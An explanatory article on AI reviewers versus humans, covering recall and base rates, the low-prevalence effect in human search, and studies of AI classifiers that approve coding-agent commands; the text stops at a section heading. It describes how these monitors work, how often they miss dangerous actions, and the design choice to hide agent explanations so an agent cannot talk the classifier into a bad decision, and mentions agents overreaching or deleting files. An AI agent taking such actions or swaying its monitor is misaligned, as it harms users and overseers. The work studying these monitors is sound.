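# When AI reviewers beat humans on average but miss rare serious defects

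## How an average score can hide missed serious defects

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks work or actions and then flags them, blocks them or lets them pass. AI reviewers now replace people in three checking roles. In code review, the system decides whether a proposed change to a program needs correction before it joins the shared code. In a security audit, it searches code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In action approval, it decides whether an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools on a person's behalf, may take its next step.

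Much of the pressure to shift to AI review comes from the volume of code. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than four fifths of the rise to AI agents. Meta responded with RADAR, which scores each change for risk, has a language model read the ones that look safe, and can merge without human review those that pass. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. Elsewhere, AI approval is newer. GitHub's AI reviewer can now give an approval that counts towards the number a change needs, if a repository's administrators turn on the setting, which is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub, 2026). PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta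 Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how widely AI review is used in open-source software. It studied 207 GitHub projects that had adopted AI review. AI agents took part in 36% of pull requests (proposed changes) in the projects that adopted AI gradually, and in 76% and 93% in the two groups that moved faster. Because the sample contains only adopters, these figures are a poor guide to GitHub as a whole. In security auditing, Anthropic's *Claude Security* follows variables from file to file, reports what looks exploitable and proposes patches, which people then review. People are less involved in approving a coding agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of its coding agent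 on the Pro, Max and Team plans have, since August 2026, started by default in a mode where a classifier checks each command instead of the user.

Companies mostly judge these handovers by averages. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. At Meta, changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look low-risk, so the comparison makes it look better than it is. Revert rates also give a reverted typo the same weight as a reverted security hole. Incident rates are a better measure of serious defects, but they leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet.

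### The four outcomes of a review

For any one kind of defect, an item under review either has the defect or is sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Item has the defect** | caught defect | missed defect |
| **Item is sound** | false alarm | correct pass |

The basic error measures are ratios of these four counts:

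- Recall = caught defects ÷ (caught defects + missed defects). The miss rate is one minus recall.
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision = caught defects ÷ (caught defects + false alarms).

The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. People often confuse the two because both depend on the number of false alarms, but a reviewer can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 sound items and ten defective ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the sound items. It raises 100 false alarms and at most ten correct flags, so at least nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

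A reviewer's threshold is how confident it must be before it flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms. Meta uses a risk model of this kind, and Adams and colleagues give as an example a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that go on to cause an incident. OpenAI has a code reviewer that checks every pull request inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted modestly lower recall in return for higher precision because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They can shift this balance with written instructions alone, from reporting only the most critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. A low recall figure may therefore result from the chosen threshold rather than from the system's inability to detect the defects.

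### Ten thousand items, two reviewers

As a made-up example, suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each check the same 10,000 items. Of these, 1,000 contain a routine defect, a common flaw that is easy to repair later. Ten others contain a serious defect, one whose consequences are large or hard to reverse, such as an exploitable vulnerability or the deletion of production data. The remaining 8,990 have no defects. The AI catches 90% of the routine defects and 40% of the serious ones, while the human catches 70% of each kind.

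| | Defects | AI catches | AI misses | Human catches | Human misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 700 | 300 |
| **Serious** | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| **All** | 1,010 | 904 | 106 | 707 | 303 |

The AI misses six serious defects and the human misses three, even though the AI has the higher overall recall. It catches 904 of the 1,010 defects (89.5%), compared with 707 (70%) for the human. Anyone who saw only the overall figures would give the job to the AI.

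The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. Overall recall equals the recall on routine defects times their share of all defects, plus the recall on serious defects times theirs:

overall recall = (1,000 ÷ 1,010) × routine recall + (10 ÷ 1,010) × serious recall

Serious defects carry just under 1% of the weight in the average. The AI's overall recall would be 89.1% if it missed all ten of them and 90.1% if it caught them all. Most readers of a benchmark table would take that difference of one percentage point for noise.

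It also takes very little for the average to favour the wrong reviewer, if serious defects are what one cares about. Routine defects outnumber serious ones by a hundred to one, so a lead of 0.3 percentage points on routine defects is enough to cancel a deficit of 30 points on serious ones. An AI that caught 703 routine defects and four serious ones would tie exactly with the human, at 707. One more routine catch would put it ahead. (Whether the AI's 200 extra routine catches are worth three extra serious misses depends on what each kind of miss costs, which the counts leave open.)

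### Why other summaries do no better

Accuracy, the share of all items that a reviewer sorts correctly, is a poor replacement for the average score. If the only question is whether each item has a serious defect, a reviewer that never flags anything sorts 9,990 of the 10,000 items correctly. Its accuracy is 99.9%, although its recall is zero. A more useful reviewer that catches seven of the ten serious defects but raises 20 false alarms makes 23 errors, which gives it a lower accuracy of 99.77%.

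Approval rates in live use have the same weakness. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a separate AI agent decides whether to allow risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The paper rightly treats this figure as a measure of usability and reports safety separately, as recall on dangerous cases. The researchers constructed these cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few real ones. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the constructed cases in which the agent overreached, for instance with an irreversible operation or an unintended transfer of data.

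Precision does not measure missed defects, because its formula uses only the items that the reviewer flagged. The address rate, which is the share of review comments after which the author changes the code, has the same limitation. OpenAI's code reviewer has an address rate of 52.7%, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. Those are respectable results, but neither figure reflects the serious defects that the reviewer missed, because a missed defect produces no comment for anyone to address or react to.

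That leaves the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that one reviewer wins. It compares the AI with a human directly, but it counts every item equally. Suppose a reviewer wins an item when it catches a defect that the other misses. If the misses of the two reviewers in the example are unrelated, the AI wins about 270 routine items and the human about 70. On the serious items, the human wins about four and the AI about one. Overall, the AI wins 79% of the decided comparisons, and its few losses on serious defects barely change that figure.

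Pooling serious items with routine ones causes the problem, and a head-to-head count of serious items alone avoids it. Anthropic published such a count for its command classifier. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Because the count included only dangerous commands, successes on routine ones could not have produced the result, which is the opposite of the one in the invented example.

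### The same problem in medical imaging

Medical researchers ran into this problem some years earlier, with real data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A category such as "fracture" contains distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled, and a model may do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high.

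Their most striking example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test cases by hand and found that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four fifths of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already under treatment and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. A hip-fracture model had a smaller gap, with a recall of 98.1% overall and 90.0% on subtle fractures, which made up 38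 of 643 cases.

Applying this finding to AI reviewers requires caution because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test radiologists on the same subsets. They remark that human experts put great effort into learning to spot rare and dangerous variants, which is a reason to expect human performance to drop less on them, but their experiments show only that a model's performance was uneven.

Rare cases are not always the hard ones. In a set of limb X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal cases showed surgical hardware, yet the model did better on them (an AUC of 0.98) than on abnormal cases as a whole (0.91). It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which was far more common but had subtle signs and unreliable labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) separates two causes of poor performance. Some kinds of case are inherently harder because they resemble the opposite category. Others suffer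 because ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a rare group contributes little. The paper proves that, for certain data and a simple linear model, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst-served group falls towards zero as the rare group's share of the data does, while a method that optimises for the worst-served group stays close to perfect.

The remedy in medicine was to report results for subsets separately. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) lists testing on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, but it also describes identifying the subsets at risk as a major challenge.

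The first question the example raises is whether the AI reviewers now in use do worse than people on serious defects. Anthropic's result on dangerous commands suggests that at least one does much better. Where the pattern does occur, the cause could be that serious defects are rare or hard to catch, that somebody set a threshold for users' comfort, or that training rewards the kind of review people like to read. Each cause calls for a different repair. The pattern is also hard to measure, because a missed defect usually leaves no trace until it does damage, and with only ten serious defects, a result of four catches against seven could easily be luck. Even with perfect measurements, somebody would still have to decide whether any number of routine catches makes up for one more serious miss and, if so, how many.

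## How rare serious flaws are, and what rarity does to reviewers

In the invented example, one item in a thousand had a serious defect. Measured rates in real software run from about one in 700 to one in 17, and much of that spread comes from the studies counting different things. All of these studies could count only the flaws that somebody had found.

### Comments, changes and audits

The lowest figure comes from code review discussions. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 432,585 review comments on four projects, dated January 2017 to June 2022. Two of the projects belong to the cloud platform OpenStack and two to Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. The team searched the comments for 122 security keywords, read the 20,995 that matched, and found 614 that identified a security defect, or 0.14% of the total.

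A flaw enters this count only if somebody noticed it during review, wrote about it and used one of the keywords. The figure can't be converted into a share of changes, because one change can attract thirty comments or none. In another respect, the count is probably too high. Reviewers raised 539 of the 614 defects (the developers themselves raised the rest). Of those 539, 39% were race conditions, where the outcome depends on which part of a program runs first, and 23% were crashes. An attacker could exploit some of these, but many are likely to be ordinary bugs.

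In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) counted code changes instead. They traced known vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code of two large open-source projects back to the commits (recorded changes) that introduced them. In the Linux kernel, they found 4,614 such commits among 993,704 commits to C and C++ code, or 0.46%. In FFmpeg, a library for processing video and audio, they found 5,101 among 88,178, or 5.8%.

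FFmpeg's code may be riskier, but the two figures also rest on different methods. For Linux, the team accepted a commit as the source of a flaw only if the developer who fixed the flaw had named it. For FFmpeg, the team used an algorithm that works backwards from the lines the fix changed, which sometimes identifies the wrong commit. In both projects, every commit without a known vulnerability counts as safe, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. FFmpeg's rate drops from 8.8% among its older commits to 2.5% among the newest, while Linux shows no drop. FFmpeg's newer code could be cleaner, or it could contain flaws that nobody has found yet. Even if people had so far found only half of the kernel's flawed commits, the true rate for Linux would still be under 1%.

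Security audits cover a whole system or component, so the rarity of serious flaws is best measured in findings per audit. OSTIF (2026), a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source software, published 24 audits in 2025. They produced 231 findings with security impact, of which 16 were critical or high in severity, 34 were medium and 181 were low or informational. Counting critical and high findings as serious, that is an average of two for every three audits, and at least eight audits had none.

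Auditors of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, find more. The platform Code4rena runs contests in which anybody can compete for prize money by finding bugs in a project's code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, counted 1,361 high-risk findings in 352 contests held between April 2021 and October 2024, an average of 3.9 per contest. Code4rena labels a bug high-risk if it can cause somebody to lose assets, and programs that handle money have many ways to do that. A larger share of smart-contract findings is also serious. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, compiled 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 firms and found that 17.2% were critical or high, compared with 7% of OSTIF's findings.

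An audit report cannot list the flaws the auditors missed, and later attacks reveal only some of them. Beyer's data include 218 attacks on blockchain projects, and in 105 of them the project had been through at least one public audit. Those 105 attacks can't all be counted as audit failures, because stolen keys, phishing and similar tricks caused about half of all the losses, and reviewing source code would not have prevented those. Many flaws in deployed code also go unexploited. Beyer cites an earlier study of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, though some of the flags were no doubt false.

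Whether serious flaws are rare therefore depends on the unit of review. A smart contract auditor can expect to find several in one contract, while someone approving Linux commits one at a time will see, judging by known flaws, about 214 sound commits for every flawed one. Rarity causes most of its trouble when the reviewer judges each small item separately.

### What a low base rate does to precision

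Part of the trouble is plain arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer checks N items and a share b of them are defective, so that b is the base rate. The reviewer has recall r and false alarm rate f. It raises bN × r correct flags and (1 − b)N × f false ones. When these go into the ratio for precision, N cancels out:

precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this to a reviewer that catches 90% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of sound items. The last column gives the false alarm rate at which half of its flags would be correct.

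| Base rate | Precision when f = 1% | False alarm rate for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 5.8% (FFmpeg commits) | 84.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.46% (Linux commits) | 29.6% | 0.42% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.09% |

The reviewer has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate in every row. Almost every flag is right on a test set where half the items are defective, but eleven flags in twelve are wrong when only one item in a thousand is defective. Concluding from recall and the false-alarm rate alone that a flag is almost certainly correct is the base-rate fallacy.

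In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of attack. Attacks make up such a small share of what these systems observe that their usefulness depends much more on how few false alarms they raise than on how many attacks they can recognise. The same is true of code. At one defect in a thousand, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 8.3% to only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lifts precision to 47%. This supports OpenAI's decision to accept slightly lower recall from its own code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms.

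Researchers have often tested vulnerability detectors on sets that are close to half defective. *Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* (2023), which introduced a detector called CodeJIT, used 8,975 dangerous commits and 11,299 safe ones. Nguyen and colleagues quote its results as 80% recall at 90% precision. If the test commits had the same mix as the whole collection, that recall and precision imply a false alarm rate of about 7%. With that rate and the Linux base rate, the formula gives a precision of 5%.

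Even this estimate assumes that recall and the false alarm rate would stay the same on real commits, which is doubtful. In the usual test sets, all the "safe" examples are commits that fix a vulnerability. Most commits in real projects have nothing to do with vulnerabilities, and a model trained to tell flaws from fixes had no such commits in its training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors from eight earlier papers, seven of which they could run on Linux. Their main score was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. When they trained the detectors on the usual near-balanced data but tested them on every kind of commit in its real proportion, the average PR-AUC on Linux fell from 0.805 to 0.017. Much of that drop comes from the lower base rate, because random guessing earns a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, which was about 0.006 in the realistic Linux test. But the average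 AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, also fell, from 0.853 to 0.681. So the detectors were also worse at telling flawed commits from sound ones, presumably because the sound ones were unlike those in the training data. A balanced test set therefore inflates a reviewer's scores through both its proportions and its choice of sound examples.

The detectors still did badly when they were trained on realistic proportions. Their average PR-AUC on Linux was 0.016, and two of them, both based on deep learning, marked practically every commit as safe. Five standard methods for correcting the imbalance, such as repeating the rare examples or discarding some of the common ones, did not help and sometimes made the results worse. These were small models built for one task, so their scores don't show what the language models that now review code can do. But when defects are rare, passing everything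 is close to the best strategy for any reviewer whose only aim is to make few errors. Such a reviewer should flag an item only when a defect is more likely than not. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must then favour a defect by at least (1 − b) ÷ b to one, where b is the share of items that are defective. The required ratio is one to one when half the items are defective, 214 to one at the Linux rate, and 999 to one when one item in a thousand is defective. If the evidence is never that strong, the reviewer will never flag anything.

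### People also miss more when targets are rare

Rarity affects human reviewers too. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" is their term for the base rate). In the founding experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in cluttered images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

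The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven in the laboratory, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

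The two readings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. That is plausible, but people may also look harder when they know their errors are being counted. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' AUC. The conflict with the mammography result is smaller than it looks, because AUC does not depend on where a reader sets the threshold, and a later reanalysis of the same readers' confidence ratings did suggest that their threshold had changed.

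The evidence from airports is thinner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but without a matching rate for common targets, we can't tell how much of that is due to rarity and how much to crowded bags or well-hidden weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which trained security officers showed the prevalence effect. Professional training does not seem to remove it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

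Most of these experiments vary how often any target appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials to study how often each particular kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players caught those 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

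Security flaws are just as unevenly spread across types. Of the 539 defects that reviewers raised in the OpenStack and Qt projects, 210 were race conditions, one was a command injection and none were SQL injections (in both kinds of injection, an attacker hides instructions in the program's input). The comments alone don't show whether injection flaws were scarce in these projects or the reviewers missed them. But if code reviewers behave like the players, they are worst at finding the flaws that almost never come up.

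### A raised threshold, a short search or a hasty key

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the answer matters for what an employer should do about it. Most of them describe the effect with signal detection theory, which splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a searcher can tell images with a target from images without one. Criterion, written c, is the searcher's threshold. Both follow from the hit rate H, which is the same thing as recall, and the false alarm rate F:

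d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher c means the searcher wants more evidence before answering "present".

An experiment that Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, published in 2007 shows how this works. Twenty people looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. For the ten who worked under the standard rules, the error rates and the values that follow from them were:

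| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

The miss rate tripled while d′ hardly moved. These searchers could tell tools from toys as well as before, but they had become much less willing to answer "present". The d′ values match so closely partly by luck, since each false alarm rate rests on fewer than ten false alarms. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues shows the same pattern on a larger scale. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The size of the shift is less certain than the interval suggests, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly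 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

A raised threshold can be sensible because, as Evans and colleagues point out, it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting things that almost never happen. On the usual assumption that evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, a searcher who wanted only to minimise total errors would have raised c by 1.04 between the first and last rows of the table. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers raised it by 0.78, a similar but smaller shift. The raised threshold is a problem only because a missed weapon or tumour is so much worse than a false alarm.

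Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner instead proposed that people stop looking too soon. After a long run of images without a target, searchers answer "absent" faster, until they give up before they would have reached the target. Eye-tracking research partly supports this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The leading account now combines the two ideas, giving searchers one threshold for calling an item a target and another for abandoning the search. The balance between them may vary with the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes misses in searches of changing displays to the threshold for calling an item a target.

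Fleck and Mitroff thought that much of the effect came from the experimental setup. They argued that people often do see the rare target, but only after they have pressed "absent" out of habit. To test this, they let the other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools as they became rarer, much like the first group. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Of the corrections, 94% fixed a miss. The first group's response times also fit this explanation. Participants sped up before a miss and slowed down by about a sixth of a second after one, although nobody had told them that they had made a mistake.

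This is a good objection to the original experiment, but a weaker one for professional review. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people, the lack of a statistically significant difference proves little. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with under three seconds per image in their experiment, so hasty key presses are an unlikely cause of missed tumours. The later mammography study found a large difference among experts doing this slow kind of work. Code review is also slow, and a reviewer can usually add a comment until the change is merged. A person who clicks "allow" on one command after another is much closer to Fleck and Mitroff's participants, but may be unable to undo a command that has already run.

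### Feedback and the search for remedies

Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift is considerably larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, which complicates any prediction about code reviewers. Most of that feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, so searchers learn how rare the targets are. In some tasks, such as watching for road hazards or looking for cancerous blood cells, people showed the shift only when they received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count doubtful examples of a category when clear ones become scarce.

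Code reviewers seldom find out what they missed, and when they do, it may be months later. On this evidence, laboratory studies with instant feedback probably exaggerate the effect to expect in code review. But the effect can't be dismissed, because it also appeared in mammography, where radiologists don't get an answer after every scan either. These experiments all used images or video, not code.

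Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them improved detection of rare targets. It interrupted long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of common targets and feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they work by making people believe that targets are common, which lowers the threshold for reporting a target without changing sensitivity.

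False feedback acts on the same belief more directly. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told searchers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses, and the searchers then found more of the rare targets. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also found that false feedback helped, as did motivation from the task itself. An employer is unlikely to use false feedback for long, since it means lying to staff about their work. Financial rewards are more honest, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal.

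One possible fix is to plant known targets among the items under review, as airports do with images of fake weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a version of this and found that catch trials led to no more detections than the existing practice of having two people read every scan.

The closest thing to a remedy tested on code is telling reviewers to focus on security. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Braz and colleagues in which explicit instructions to do this greatly increased reviewers' chances of finding a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist to the instructions brought no further improvement. The experiment did not vary how rare the flaws were, so it did not test the low-prevalence effect. But it suggests that reviewers overlook many flaws they are able to recognise. Either a raised threshold or a short search would produce this pattern.

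### Do language models react to rarity?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a language model flags the same flawed code at several base rates of flaws. The closest study is *Effectiveness Assessment of Recent Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which asked three models whether images contained a target, such as a camouflaged object. All three answered yes more often than targets occurred, whereas people lean towards answering no when targets are rare. The models are now long out of date, and the study did not test whether their lean towards yes would change if targets became rarer.

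AI reviewers commonly read each change in a fresh session, and there is little reason to expect a low-prevalence effect when they do. The model has no run of sound changes to learn from, so its chance of flagging a flawed commit is the same whether the previous ten commits were sound or the previous ten thousand. People can't review this way, and it may turn out to be one of the advantages of AI review.

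The advantage is less certain when a model supervises an agent through a long session and can see its own earlier approvals. A few hundred harmless commands, each followed by "allow", could shift its threshold much as a run of empty images shifts a person's. Rarity can also affect a model during training, as it did with the two commit detectors that learned to pass almost everything. It can also lead an operator to raise the threshold, because the precision formula implies that most flags will be wrong when serious flaws are rare, and developers complain about the false alarms.

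The question about long sessions would be easy to answer. A researcher could place one dangerous command after ten harmless ones, after a hundred and after a thousand, and compare how often the model blocks it.

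## AI and human approval of risky commands

Coding agents run commands on the user's computer, and a wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, where the agent shows the command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Nearly every command is harmless, just as nearly every bag is in baggage screening, but unlike a screener, the user has to fit dozens or hundreds of decisions a day around other work.

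Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most commands deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object to some of what they read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the user couldn't tell from the text of the command what it would do.

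Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a mode in which a second model answers the prompt instead of the user.

### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the system as it stood in March. An action can pass through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once, and so do actions that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores advance approvals that are too broad, such as one covering every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything.
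2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, since the user can review and undo them through the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It first acts as a fast filter, giving a one-word verdict under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides.

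The last step, reasoning, is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% with the filter alone to 0.4%, but the system also missed more of the dangerous actions.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and turning off logging. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Without the explanations or tool output, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked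 the name up or invented it.

The agent receives the reason for a block and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. The reviewer refused seven requests. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

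### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's study of its command classifier, published in August 2026, is the most direct comparison of AI and human approval so far. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

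The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

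The sample is too large for luck to explain the gap. The table also shows that the testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Both probably missed some commands because the danger was less obvious.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low-prevalence effect or boredom could explain this decline. Differences between people could also explain part of it, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length, which is some evidence that a long run of harmless commands doesn't make a model less likely to block a dangerous one. However, agents now work for hours and can issue far more than fifty commands.

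There are good reasons to doubt that the gap would be this wide elsewhere. Anthropic sells the product, designed the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Their expertise is also unclear, because the article calls them professional testers, while its chart caption, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), calls them paid developers. This matters because someone who can't read terminal commands can't judge them. However, real users approve 97% of prompts, so the testers' habit of clicking "allow" was not unusual.

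The choice of commands probably matters more. They were clearly dangerous, and because the vendor had swapped them in, probably nothing in the session had called for them. This made the task easier for the classifier, which didn't have to decide whether the user had agreed to something risky. It also made the task easier for the testers, who still failed. So the study is strong evidence that people who answer prompts all day overlook obvious dangers, but weak evidence about dangers that take some thought to recognise.

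Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the testers' high threshold for refusing. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds. The formula for sensitivity then gives a d′ of about 0.8. With a d′ that low, the testers could have caught 89% of the dangerous commands only by refusing about two thirds of the harmless ones as well. Greater suspicion alone would therefore not have closed the gap. (The formula assumes that people weigh up every prompt. Testers who didn't read the prompts at all had no threshold to adjust.)

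Willison accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is an improvement, but he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### The comparison from real sessions

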